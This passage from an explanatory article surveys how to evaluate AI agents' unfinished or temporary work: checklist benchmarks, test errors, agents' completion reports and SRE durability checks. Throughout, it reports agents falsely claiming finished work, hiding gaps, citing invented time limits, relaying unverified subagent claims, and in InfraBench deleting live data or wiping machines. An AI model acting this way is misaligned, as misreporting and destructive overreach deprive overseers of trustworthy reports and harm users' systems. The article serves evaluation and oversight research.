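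Some unfinished work is hard to express as a test. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test score with checklists written by experienced engineers. Its benchmark has 60 tasks and 1,287 criteria, with a median of 22 per task. The agent never sees the criteria. They cover whether the code works and whether the agent checked its work, warned of risks and accurately reported what it had done.

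The paper illustrates the format with an invented request in which a user wants the server to acknowledge incoming messages even when processing them fails, so that partners stop resending them. A failed message could then be lost for good. An agent meets the criterion if it uses any design that preserves failed messages, or if it follows the request and clearly warns the user. A conventional test would have to be written for one of these solutions.

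A grading model, GPT-6 Sol, reads the transcript, inspects and runs the code, and treats test results as evidence. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most serious classes, so each criterion acts much like the gates in the previous section. These classes contain 374 criteria, about six per task, and 54% of them concern something other than whether the code works.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, at 52.2% of attempts, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 50.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 46.1%. Thirteen of the 19 models passed 18.9% or less. Like *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the benchmark is weighted towards hard tasks, because each task began from a point where a leading model had failed.

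In one task, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split a donation among several organisations. Opus 5.5 built it, and 267 tests passed. But the app already had this feature, and the agent had come across the code for it. More tests of the new code would not have revealed the problem, because the new code worked. The company would have to maintain two versions of the feature or pay someone to remove one.

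Reviewers can disagree about checklist criteria, a problem that tests avoid. On five tasks, two engineers gave the same verdict on 85% of the criteria, and three candidate grading models agreed with the first engineer about as often. Agreement might have been lower if the engineers had not seen the models' verdict wherever all three models agreed. GPT-6 Sol, which does the actual grading, was not one of those three.

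Agreement of 85% still leaves a lot of room for error under such a strict rule. If disagreements were independent and just as common on the most serious criteria, two engineers would agree on all six in only about 38% of attempts (0.85⁶). Both could still fail an attempt for different reasons, but a reviewer who wants a list of remaining work needs each verdict to be right.

### Finished work that fails the tests

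Tests can also reject finished work. A hidden test for the export feature might look for a file called `invoices.pdf`, although the request never specified a filename. An agent that chose `export.pdf` would fail, and a reviewer would wrongly list PDF export as missing.

Datacurve reports that its audit of SWE-bench Pro's tests found 8% false positives (incorrect work that passed) and 25% false negatives (correct work that failed). The company gives these figures while promoting a rival benchmark, Deep SWE, and its announcement doesn't explain how it did the audit or what the percentages are shares of.

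The missing definition matters. Suppose the tests reject 25% of correct solutions and accept 8% of incorrect ones. If q is the share of an agent's solutions that are correct, its expected pass rate is

P = 0.75q + 0.08(1 − q)

An agent that solved 60% of the tasks would score about 48%, and a perfect agent would score 75%. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models had reached 80.3% on the public tasks. So either Datacurve's percentages mean something else, or they don't apply to those models, which may have become better at guessing the details that strict tests require.

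OpenAI's July 2026 audit supports the general complaint. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each of those. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the total, while a separate review by agents and a researcher put the share at 27.4%. Some tests enforced details missing from the request. Others checked too little and let incomplete work pass, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

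False failures seem much rarer on the screened tasks of SWE-bench Verified. METR showed maintainers patches for 27 issues that had failed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues.

Even rare test errors add up when a long task must pass every test. If each of 30 tests has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting correct work, and the errors are independent, a flawless solution would fail about 45% of the time. Some of the assignments marked incomplete in SWE-CoWork could therefore be finished, so a reviewer should compare each failed test with the request before asking the agent to change its work.

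## Does the agent say what it left undone?

If the agent honestly listed what it left undone, the reviewer could skip much of this checking. In the export example, the agent met seven of the ten requirements but claimed to have met them all, so its report omitted the three gaps that the reviewer most needed to know about. An evaluator can measure the honesty of the agent's report separately from the quality of its work.

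### Comparing claims with checks

The evaluator starts from the list of required items. One person records whether the report claims each item is complete, and another checks the software without having read the report. Keeping the two apart matters because, as Yang and colleagues note, models that grade agents can give credit for confident closing language. Each item is then either done or not done, and either claimed or not claimed. Two rates follow from the counts:

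- false completion rate = items claimed but not done ÷ all items claimed
- disclosure rate = unfinished items that the report says are unfinished ÷ all unfinished items

Silence about an unfinished item doesn't count as disclosure. The table compares four reports that the agent could have written about the same export code.

| Report | Claimed, done | Claimed, not done | Not claimed, done | Not claimed, not done | False completion rate | Disclosure rate |
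|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (claims all ten) | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/10 = 30% | 0/3 = 0% |
| Partly candid | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/7 = 14% | 1/3 = 33% |
| Accurate | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0/7 = 0% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Over-cautious (calls all ten unfinished) | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | No claims | 3/3 = 100% |

The partly candid report claims that password protection is done, says that PDF export is missing, and doesn't mention large exports or one requirement that works. Password protection, PDF export and large exports are all unfinished. The report discloses only PDF export, so its disclosure rate is one in three, even though it claims only one of the unfinished items as done.

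The over-cautious report makes no false claims and has a perfect disclosure rate, but the reviewer would still have to check all ten items. Only the count of finished items that the agent didn't claim reveals this problem. Yang and colleagues propose a similar test, in which the evaluator keeps the work fixed and compares an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report of it. All three should get the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting.

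Both rates depend on the quality of the checks. If the evaluator relied on the weak password test, the original report's false completion rate would fall from 30% to 20%. A rate also depends on whether it counts whole reports or individual claims. Yang and colleagues' figure of 37% is a share of reports, but the reports they used to test their detector averaged nearly six checkable claims each, so a report can be counted in the 37% and still be mostly accurate.

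### Greenblatt's account

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described agents that stop early and oversell the result. On large, loosely specified tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 regularly left parts out and then reported that it had finished. It was most likely to skip the harder parts, where a gap was less apparent. Its reports often listed at length everything it had done. Any mention of a gap tended to be inconspicuous, sometimes in a limitations section that didn't make clear the agent had simply skipped the work.

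In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for a slow operation, and to let users interrupt it at certain points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The agent didn't let users interrupt the program, and it did no testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

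When Greenblatt asked the agent whether it had made the conversion, it acknowledged that it hadn't. He found that the agent usually admitted right away that it hadn't completed the full instructions when asked directly. Reviewers can add this question with very little effort.

Using a second AI as the reviewer worked less well. It gave a reasonable picture of simpler cases when Greenblatt told it to distrust existing write-ups. But some reviewers believed write-ups that presented failed work as successful, occasionally even when the instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for. If a reviewer objected, the working agent might call the gap future work or cite time limits that didn't exist. Greenblatt also set up the harness so that the agent could exit only after printing a sentence confirming that it had completed the task and a checklist. The agent sometimes printed the sentence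 when it was false.

All this comes mainly from one person's use of two models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. The essay gives few counts. Greenblatt often works on very hard tasks that are difficult to check, and he leaves agents running unattended for long periods. He expected these problems to be much rarer in ordinary, closely supervised software work, and thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year.

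Critics of the essay, including some AI company employees, thought it made current models sound worse than they are. They said that models don't appear to pursue hidden goals or strategically cover up their mistakes, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Others attributed much of the behaviour to a lack of skill. Greenblatt agreed that models usually admit mistakes and that scheming is very unlikely today, but was less sure that they don't strategically cover up mistakes. The disagreement is mostly about motive, and the reviewer of the asynchronous code would have been misled either way.

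### How often agents disclose a gap

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often agents disclose incomplete work. It tested twelve models on five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. The prompts asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. All the files fit within each model's context window, so the jobs were feasible.

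The researchers used the session's record to check which files the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file. A grading model then compared this record with the agent's final response and saved report. In 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%, the agent had missed at least one file completely. The table shows what the agent told the user in those runs, for four of the models and overall.

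| Model | Incomplete runs | Disclosed the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| All twelve | 774 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of false claims, but it disclosed the gap in its work less often than Opus 5 because it usually said nothing about it. An evaluation that reports only the false-claim rate or only the disclosure rate can therefore rank these models in the wrong order for a reviewer who needs to know about gaps.

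Overall, in at least 53% of the runs where agents claimed a complete review, the claim was false. Agents made false claims in 409 runs, and they could have made true ones in at most 366, because only that many runs covered every file. The 53% figure is lenient, because many of those 366 runs left parts of the files unread.

False claims of a complete review also hid defects from the user. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that made these claims missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a partial review missed 77%, but they had warned the user.

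Requiring agents to delegate parts of the job to other agents improved coverage. But when the review still fell short, the six models in that experiment failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of those runs. Delegation also adds another report that somebody has to check, and Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

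These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary coding. The researchers designed the jobs to demand thoroughness, partly because simpler jobs didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. Reviewing files also differs from building a feature, where a failed test may alert the agent to a gap.

AI companies publish their own measurements in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the file-review study, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of all its runs. The two figures can both be right because the tasks and definitions differ, so neither is a general honesty score. Anthropic's system cards also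 report that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something false when instructed to, though this isn't evidence about unfinished work.

According to Smyth and colleagues, METR reported in 2026 that agents cheated more often on its hardest tasks, and documented agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. This fits Greenblatt's impression that the problem is worst near the limit of what a model can do. Agents' reports on long tasks may therefore be least reliable where the most work remains.

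### What agents say when they stop

Many long tasks have no natural end. AutoLab is a benchmark of 36 research-engineering tasks, such as making a program faster, with budgets of two to twelve hours. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how seven models ended their AutoLab runs. In about 66% of the runs analysed, the agent chose to stop, typically with around two thirds of its time unused.

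Zheng and colleagues used keyword rules to classify the final messages of 443 voluntary stops, and 86.7% contained a claim of completion. Such a claim can be true if the agent delivered a working program, even one that could still be faster. But in about 40% of these cases, another run of the same model on the same task overtook the stopped run. Because claims of completion are so common, a reviewer can't learn much from them about how far the work got.

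More specific claims were somewhat more informative. When the agent said it had reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns, another run overtook it 24% of the time, compared with 46% for other completion claims.

About 11% of the stops happened without the agent deciding to finish. The agent announced its next step and the turn ended, wrote a command as ordinary text that the harness never ran, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. Other runs overtook these 66% of the time. The harness should record these stops as interruptions, since the agent never claimed to be done and had no chance to list what was missing.

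### Misreporting or failing to notice

A false report doesn't prove that the agent knew it was false. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said this would ensure they existed. But the code discarded every database command because each block began with a comment. The agent found the mistake only after the user restarted the server, saw the same errors and challenged it. It could have tested the code before making its claim, but nothing in the session had yet contradicted that claim.

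Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that agents admitted were false after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often based on a real edit or a passing check. In one case, an agent raised a service's limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the page still requested only 100. The sample leaves out false claims that nobody noticed, so the mix of errors across all false claims may be different.

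One way to separate misreporting from honest mistakes is to count only claims that the agent's own records contradict. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* checks which files the agent opened, so an agent that read everything but misunderstood it isn't counted as overclaiming. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build and improve other agents, likewise doesn't count a report as unsupported merely because the work later fails a hidden test.

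All nine unsupported reports in *AgentSWE* claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that reviewers can mostly trust admissions of failure and should spend their time checking claims of success. In one of the unsupported reports, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. The agent may have lost track of its last edit, which a record of its actions can't rule out.

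Greenblatt's direct question suggests a stronger test. After the agent reports, the evaluator copies the session, turns off the copy's tools so that it can answer only from what the agent has already seen, and asks which requirements remain unfinished. If the copy names the missing item, the information was available to the agent when it wrote the report. If neither the copy nor a fresh model reading the same transcript can name it, the omission was probably hard to notice.

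Asking an agent whether it left anything undone can prompt a false admission, because the question hints that something is wrong. Greenblatt asked an agent to look for issues when there were none, and it kept asking where the problem was. Evaluators should therefore ask the same question after runs in which the agent finished the task, and count only answers that name the right gap. Even a correct answer can't show whether the agent knew about the gap all along or worked it out when asked.

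Disclosure also depends on the instructions the agent gets at the start. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark of software built from incomplete client requests, tells the agent to "honestly identify anything unfinished" before delivery. An evaluator could run the same tasks with and without this instruction. If it greatly raised the disclosure rate, that would mean agents can often find their gaps but don't report them unless asked. A user could then fix much of the problem by adding one sentence to the prompt.

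Training may be part of the cause. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced false claims by its model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. To reduce such claims, the company began training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still failed to disclose the gap in 94% of their incomplete file reviews. The training did not solve the problem, but it may have helped, since the study didn't compare models with and without it.

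A reviewer who needs to decide today can have another model check the report against the full record. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that looks for the kinds of false claim they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in a sample of real reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught only 60%. Access to the record helps against the persuasive write-ups that Greenblatt describes, but reviewers still need to test the software when the record can't settle a claim.

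### Can the next agent work out what remains?

If an agent's report doesn't disclose unfinished work, another agent that takes over might still find it in the project's records. *Take It From Here* comes closest to testing this. It uses 37 tasks from seven projects and gives six combinations of model and harness the files of an ongoing project, a new request and the earlier conversation, which averages 187 messages.

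Three checks test whether the project builds or opens properly, whether the requested change works, and whether earlier requirements that still apply are met. The researchers also replaced the full conversation with shorter or corrected records, and the average results are below.

| What the agent received | Project builds | Requested change works | Earlier requirements hold | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
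| Full conversation | 58.6% | 6.3% | 51.4% | 4.95% |
| Relevant messages only | 47.3% | 3.2% | 40.5% | 2.70% |
| Correct requirements before the request | 60.4% | 5.0% | 54.1% | 4.50% |
| Correct requirements after the request | 96.4% | 9.0% | 91.0% | 8.11% |

The projects passed the first and third checks before the agents started, so an agent that changed nothing would have scored 100% on both. When agents had the full conversation, about half the runs ended with earlier requirements broken or nothing delivered. Giving agents an accurate statement of the final requirements prevented most of these failures but helped much less with the new work.

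In a separate test on 349 requests, the models had to write out the requirements without changing the project. GPT-6 Astra found 92% of the relevant messages, but only 23% of the messages it selected were relevant. No model wrote a completely correct set of updated requirements for any of the 312 requests that were clear enough to act on. In one case, a client asked to move the battery connector on a circuit board. Claude Opus 5.5 had correctly noted that the board needed eight mounting holes, but it left the whole mechanical layout out of its updated requirements.

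An agent that takes over can easily lose a requirement that its predecessor knew about. In *Take It From Here*, the agent has to recover what the client wants and gets no handover note listing what remains, so the paper doesn't test whether the agent can also find work that its predecessor left unfinished. A direct test would give four agents the same half-finished repository. One would get the original report, another an accurate list of gaps, a third the full transcript and a fourth no record. The evaluator would count how many of the remaining items each agent finished.

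Yang and colleagues suggest that such records should store each established result with its evidence and list pending checks separately, though they haven't tested whether this helps. For the export feature, the entry on large exports would record that one finished on the running server after the agent raised the timeout in memory, and that nobody has tried another since a restart.

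## Does a fix still hold after a wait, a restart or a repeat of the fault?

An agent can note in its handover record that nobody has tried a large export since a restart, but the next agent still won't know whether the fix holds. An evaluator can find out with a durability check, which exposes the running software to something that will probably happen anyway, such as more traffic, a restart or the same fault again.

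Most of the evidence comes from tests of site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping services running. The agent gets a broken service and usually has 30 to 60 minutes to fix it. These sessions are shorter than the software projects in earlier sections, but the evaluator planted the fault and knows its cause, so a temporary fix is easier to recognise.

Engineers in this field distinguish mitigation from repair. A mitigation is any action that reduces the impact of a breakage, such as clearing a cache, according to the summary of a talk by Mace (2019), a site reliability engineer at Google. A repair removes the cause. The export agent mitigated the problem with large exports by raising the server's timeout in memory, but it left the slow export code unchanged.

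### What each step exposes

| After the agent stops, the evaluator | Temporary fix this exposes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps traffic flowing | A change that clears the symptom only briefly | The agent restarts a server whose memory soon fills up again |
| Restarts the service | A change that exists only in memory | The timeout returns to thirty seconds |
| Triggers the fault again | A change that ends one occurrence and leaves the cause | The agent cancels a stuck export, and the next large one gets stuck too |
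| Looks for residue | A workaround that the agent should have removed | The agent switches off a security check during the repair and leaves it off |

Evaluators often have to combine these steps to find a problem. For example, the invoicing server looks healthy after a restart and small exports succeed, so the evaluator also has to request a large export to see the failure.

Suppose the agent had instead written the ten-minute timeout into the configuration file. The fix would survive a restart, and a single large export would finish. But if the server has eight workers (the processes that handle requests), eight customers running ten-minute exports at once would block everyone else. The agent would have made its temporary fix permanent without repairing the underlying fault, and only heavier traffic would reveal this.

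A restart can also hide a fault, because it clears the service's memory and drops stuck connections. An evaluator who restarts the service immediately may remove a symptom that the agent left behind. It is safer to watch the service under traffic both before and after the restart.

Many benchmarks stop before testing whether a fix lasts. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards, and that ITBench passes it when the alert clears. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) checks both that the planted fault is gone and that the system is healthy again, but the paper describes no waiting period or restart.

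### Restarts and residue in InfraBench

Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness on the 12 tasks of *InfraBench*, with three attempts at each. The tasks range from restoring power to a physical machine to recovering a database. The benchmark has four gates, or stages of checking:

- immediate: did the agent achieve what the task asked for?
- live: does the system stay available under sustained work or repeated probes?
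- restart: do the settings and the repair survive a restart?
- decommissioning: did the agent remove what it should have, without leaving residue?

Each task uses only the gates that suit it. For their analysis, Gao and colleagues sorted the individual checks into three groups by what they test.

| Type of check | Passed | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 1,276 | 1,395 | 91.5% |
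| Durability | 131 | 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup | 189 | 486 | 38.9% |

The table's rates for repairs that work (91%), last (81%) and leave nothing behind (39%) come from different mixes of tasks, and a single attempt can contribute several checks. The rates therefore don't follow the same set of repairs through three stages. All 486 cleanup results come from two tasks. In the university incident described earlier, agents passed 1 of 54 checks for the leftover incident marker. In a task about a computing cluster's job scheduler, they passed 188 of 432 cleanup checks. If the two tasks counted equally, the cleanup rate would be 23% instead of 39%, and neither figure estimates how often agents clean up in general.

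A survival rate would need to follow the same attempts from one stage to the next. Suppose 40 of 54 attempts restore a service, and 30 of those 40 fixes still work after a restart. The survival rate is 30/40, or 75%, but only 30/54, or 56%, of all attempts pass the restart check. The 80.9% for durability is more like the second calculation, since some of the failures may come from attempts that never fixed the fault.

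In a network-repair task, some agents changed the live settings without saving them to the configuration, the same mistake the export agent made with its timeout. In a task on Ceph, a distributed storage system, agents fixed the visible faults but left a hidden setting that kept slowing the recovery of individual devices. Of the 18 combinations, 15 missed a hidden configuration entry at least once, and all 18 left some residue, such as packaging files from the scheduler task. These counts don't show how often each mistake happened, because a combination is counted after a single lapse in any attempt.

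Gao and colleagues attribute these failures to agents stopping at a visible sign of success without checking what else they had to do. They also found that some agents deleted live database copies or wiped a machine to force it back into its cluster. Such a repair could easily survive a restart, so an evaluator also needs to check that the original data is intact.

### Repairs that didn't last in Incident-Arena

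The 20 tasks in *Incident-Arena* use three applications: an online shop, business-management software and a workplace chat system modelled on Slack. The applications run on Kubernetes, a system that starts, stops and restarts the parts of a large application. Fu and colleagues ran ten models three times at every available reasoning level, for a total of 3,000 trials. Each agent had an hour and could declare the repair complete at any point.

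When the agent declares that it is finished or runs out of time, the harness shuts it down and waits for the next full cycle of test traffic. It then measures errors, response times and successful requests for 180 seconds and compares them with limits taken from a healthy version of the application. The evaluator also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then checks whether the repaired setting is still in place. Further checks look for damaged data and for changes outside the permitted area. Failing any of these checks fails the trial, and the grading doesn't use a language model.

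On every task, a scripted reference repair passes these checks and an agent that does nothing fails them. Testing the do-nothing agent matters because real faults often clear by themselves. In *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues examined 156 serious incidents on a platform that runs language models. In 48% of them, engineers only confirmed that no action was needed. If such a fault cleared during an evaluator's wait, an agent that did nothing would get credit for a repair.

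GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, averaged over the reasoning levels. The other eight models passed between 26% and 44%. Fu and colleagues classified 1,948 failures, but the paper's pass counts imply about 1,861, so the shares below are approximate.

In 782 of the failures, or 40%, a change was in place when the agent declared the repair complete, but it didn't survive a restart or the next time the fault was triggered. In 756, or 39%, the agent declared the repair complete while the service was still outside its healthy limits under continuing traffic. Some failures belong to both groups. When the researchers assigned each failure to a single class, each group held roughly a quarter of the total.

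Twelve of the tasks have more than one planted fault. In 595 trials on these tasks, the agent carried out part but not all of the reference repair, and only 15 of those trials passed. Agents declared the task complete in 549 of the 595 trials (92%). Declaring a task complete was also how an agent ended its session early, so some agents may have done it because they had run out of ideas, even though these declarations look like the false completion claims in the previous section.

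In 507 failures, damage from the fault, such as duplicated or inconsistent records, was still there. Waiting longer wouldn't remove duplicates already in a database, so the agent has to find and correct them as part of the repair.

### Why agents that waited longer did worse

Although many declarations were premature, Fu and colleagues found that agents that waited longer before declaring the repair complete did worse. The table covers trials in which the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, grouped by the time between its last correct action and its declaration.

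| Time before declaring | Trials | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |

Task difficulty doesn't explain this pattern. On 11 of the 12 tasks with enough trials to compare, agents that declared within two minutes passed more often than those that took at least five, by 20 percentage points on average across the tasks.

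However, the agents chose how long to wait. An agent that sees healthy measurements can declare the fix complete immediately, while one that sees errors has a reason to keep investigating. A long delay may therefore be a sign that something was already wrong.

Many agents also kept changing things after they had found the right repair. Agents that made no further changes passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that kept making changes. In 329 trials, the agent had the full repair in place and then failed a safety check. The most common reasons were moving a maintenance job to another unsafe time and raising a database connection limit above the permitted maximum.

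The result supports advice to leave a correct repair alone. It doesn't show that watching the service without changing it is harmful, because the agents that waited were often still editing. It also isn't a reason to drop the evaluator's wait, which begins after the agent can no longer change anything. A direct test would freeze the system after the last correct action and let the agent take its final look after a random delay.

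Another 340 trials with the full repair failed only because the service hadn't recovered. Sometimes a queue was still emptying, and a few more minutes might have been enough. More often, the damage already done kept the service outside its limits, and in most of these trials it never recovered during the graded period.

An agent that checks its repair can still be misled if it checks at the wrong moment. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues had a hidden process reintroduce a database fault about once a second, so that no repair could hold. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported the fault resolved after a test write succeeded in the brief gap before the fault returned. All 11 repairs failed the evaluator's checks under continued traffic. Several test writes over ten seconds would probably have revealed the fault to the agent.

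### New faults while old repairs are settling

On a real service, new problems arrive before anyone knows whether the last repair worked. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) reproduce this by injecting about 60 faults over 60 minutes and then observing the system for another 30. On average, about six faults are active at once, with a peak of 11. Some arrive as ordinary code changes that passed the project's tests. The agent gets a turn every two minutes, each time with its notes and all the alerts so far.

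Each fault stays active for four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removes it. To get credit for a repair, the agent must act on an affected service, and the symptom must then stay away until the fault is removed. If no symptom appeared, the evaluator checks whether the agent corrected the faulty code or setting. In the paper's example, an agent restarts a service and the symptom disappears, but it returns while the fault is still active. The agent gets no credit, though it would have passed a single check after the restart.

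In one of the few successes, a method called Keep-agent rolled a service back to its previous version at minute 65. The symptom was gone by minute 70 and did not return before the benchmark removed the fault at minute 72, so the repair had to hold for only about two minutes. In another run, Claude Code found the correct rollback at minute 52. The benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback had taken effect, so the repair counted as a failure even though it might have lasted for months.

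None of the ten methods repaired more than 2.4% of the faults, averaged over the three applications. This is much lower than the pass rates in the other two benchmarks, but it isn't a measure of durability, because the failures also include faults that the agent never noticed, wrong remedies and correct remedies that came too late. The researchers used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and acknowledge that neither is among the most capable.

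Lack of time and the number of faults probably explain part of the result. When Tian and colleagues injected only five faults and left them active until the end of the run, the ReAct method repaired 50% of them, compared with 0.6% in the full runs. These shorter runs also differed in other ways, such as their schedules and the interval between turns, so the comparison doesn't show which difference raised the repair rate.

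The final 30 minutes add little evidence about whether fixes last, because the benchmark itself removes the last faults early in that period. A version of the benchmark that left each fault in place would show whether the first repairs survived the agent's later work on the same services.

### How far can minutes stand in for months?

A few minutes of observation can reveal only what happens in those minutes. Suppose the event that would undo a fix happens at random, once every m minutes on average. The chance that it happens at least once in an observation period of T minutes is

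P = 1 − exp(−T/m)

T/m is the expected number of such events during the period, and the exponential term is the chance of seeing none. The table compares a three-minute period, as in *Incident-Arena*, with a half-hour period.

| Event happens on average once per | Chance of seeing it in 3 minutes | Chance of seeing it in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Minute | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| Hour | 4.9% | 39% |
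| Day | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Week | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Month | 0.007% | 0.07% |

A three-minute wait is long enough to check whether a fix holds in some of the *Incident-Arena* tasks, because messages in those tasks stall every minute. If the fault appears only after a monthly event, even a 30-minute wait is nearly useless. But an evaluator who knows what the event is can often cause it, for example by restarting a server instead of waiting up to a month for the next planned restart.

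Repeating the trigger is especially useful for faults that leave the system healthy between occurrences. One example from Clark and colleagues is a hotel-booking service that gives up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. The service handles 3,000 requests a second until a brief shortage of processing power slows it down. Requests then time out and retry together, which could add as many as 90,000 attempts a second. These retries keep the service overloaded after the shortage ends, which engineers call a metastable failure.

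An agent could end the overload by blocking traffic for a minute. The service might then run normally for weeks under its usual traffic, with the same timeout and retry settings. The longer it ran, the better the fix would look, but a second brief shortage of processing power would show almost immediately that the fix was temporary.

Repeating a fault with the same trigger shows only whether the fix handles that trigger. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an incident at Microsoft in which a malicious user got around a limit on request size. Engineers blocked the user and also made the service enforce the limit. Blocking the user alone would have stopped a repeat from the same account but not from a new one. An evaluator should therefore vary the details of the trigger, such as the account used.

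Some failures build up over time and have no single trigger. Suppose a server has 2,000 megabytes of free memory and a bug uses up 10 of them every hour. The server will crash after 200 hours, but in three minutes it loses only half a megabyte, which nobody would notice. If each request adds to the loss, the evaluator can send a hundred times the normal traffic and see the crash in two hours.

Replacing a real wait with a shorter test only works if the evaluator knows what causes the failure. A real wait can also reveal problems nobody thought to test for, such as another company changing a system that the repair depends on. But long waits are expensive, and no test of a running service can show how long a shortcut will stay in the source code.

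### When a temporary fix is the right first step

An agent that fails a durability check may still have chosen the right action. If customers can't send invoices, a one-minute restart is better than a two-day redesign, provided somebody still does the redesign. In an article for O'Reilly, Mace proposes judging a team's incident management by its "time to mitigate" instead of its "time to fix", because the aim is to shorten the time users spend with a broken service.

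Human engineers also usually resolve serious incidents without fixing the code. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of all the incidents with a code fix. They used improvised fixes in 22.4% and returned to an earlier version in 15.2%. In another 5.4% they raised a configured limit. Chen and colleagues describe this as a short-term strategy and give the example of lengthening a timeout, as the export agent did.

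*What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), a summary of research by Liu and colleagues, reports that engineers ended 56% of incidents caused by software bugs without patching the faulty code. This figure shows that temporary fixes are normal in an emergency, but the incident reports don't record whether engineers patched the code later.

O'Reilly's *Incident Response* describes a Google Home release that Google's engineers halted because it was sending too many requests. One developer linked the problem to a known bug, which the team already planned to fix after that release. The team asked for a temporary increase in the request quota and resumed the rollout. This was a reasonable way to gain time, but the team still had to confirm that the bug explained the extra requests, release the fix and lower the quota again. If nobody lowers the quota, it may hide the next overload.

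A rollback is harder to judge because it can pass all four steps in the first table. The old version survives traffic and restarts, and the fault doesn't return when the evaluator repeats the trigger. But the defect is still in the newer code, and customers have lost that version's other changes. *SRE-Marathon* gives a rollback the same credit as a corrected patch, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. The evaluator can tell the two apart by releasing the newer code again and checking whether the fault returns.

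A fair evaluation would therefore mark the mitigation and the follow-up separately. The mitigation mark would depend on how soon users had a working service. The follow-up mark would depend on whether the agent had replaced its temporary fix by the end of the session or, if there wasn't time, recorded what remained to be done and what would undo the fix. The export agent would earn the mitigation mark, but it would earn part of the follow-up mark only if it had opened a ticket warning that the timeout would lapse at the next restart.

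An evaluator can assign these marks without guessing the agent's intentions, and such guesses are much less reliable. Fu and colleagues had four models look for cheating, including cases where an agent deliberately passed off a temporary recovery as a lasting fix. On the same 2,272 trials, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% as at least suspicious, while GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%.

The cleanup checks would also have to depend on what the agent had achieved. In the university incident from *InfraBench*, a correct repair removed the cause, so the agent should have closed the incident. If it had only restored the service temporarily, it would have been right to leave the incident marked open, because closing it would have hidden the remaining work.

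## Does work left undone make the next change harder?

Another kind of delayed check involves changing the code, unlike the waits and restarts in the previous section. The evaluator gives an agent a new task in the repository that the last agent left and checks whether it succeeds. If the invoicing company next asks for password-protected PDFs by email, the agent has to build PDF export and password protection before it can start on the email.

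A later task can expose gaps that nobody wrote a test for, but an agent may also fail that task because it is hard.

### Chains of tasks

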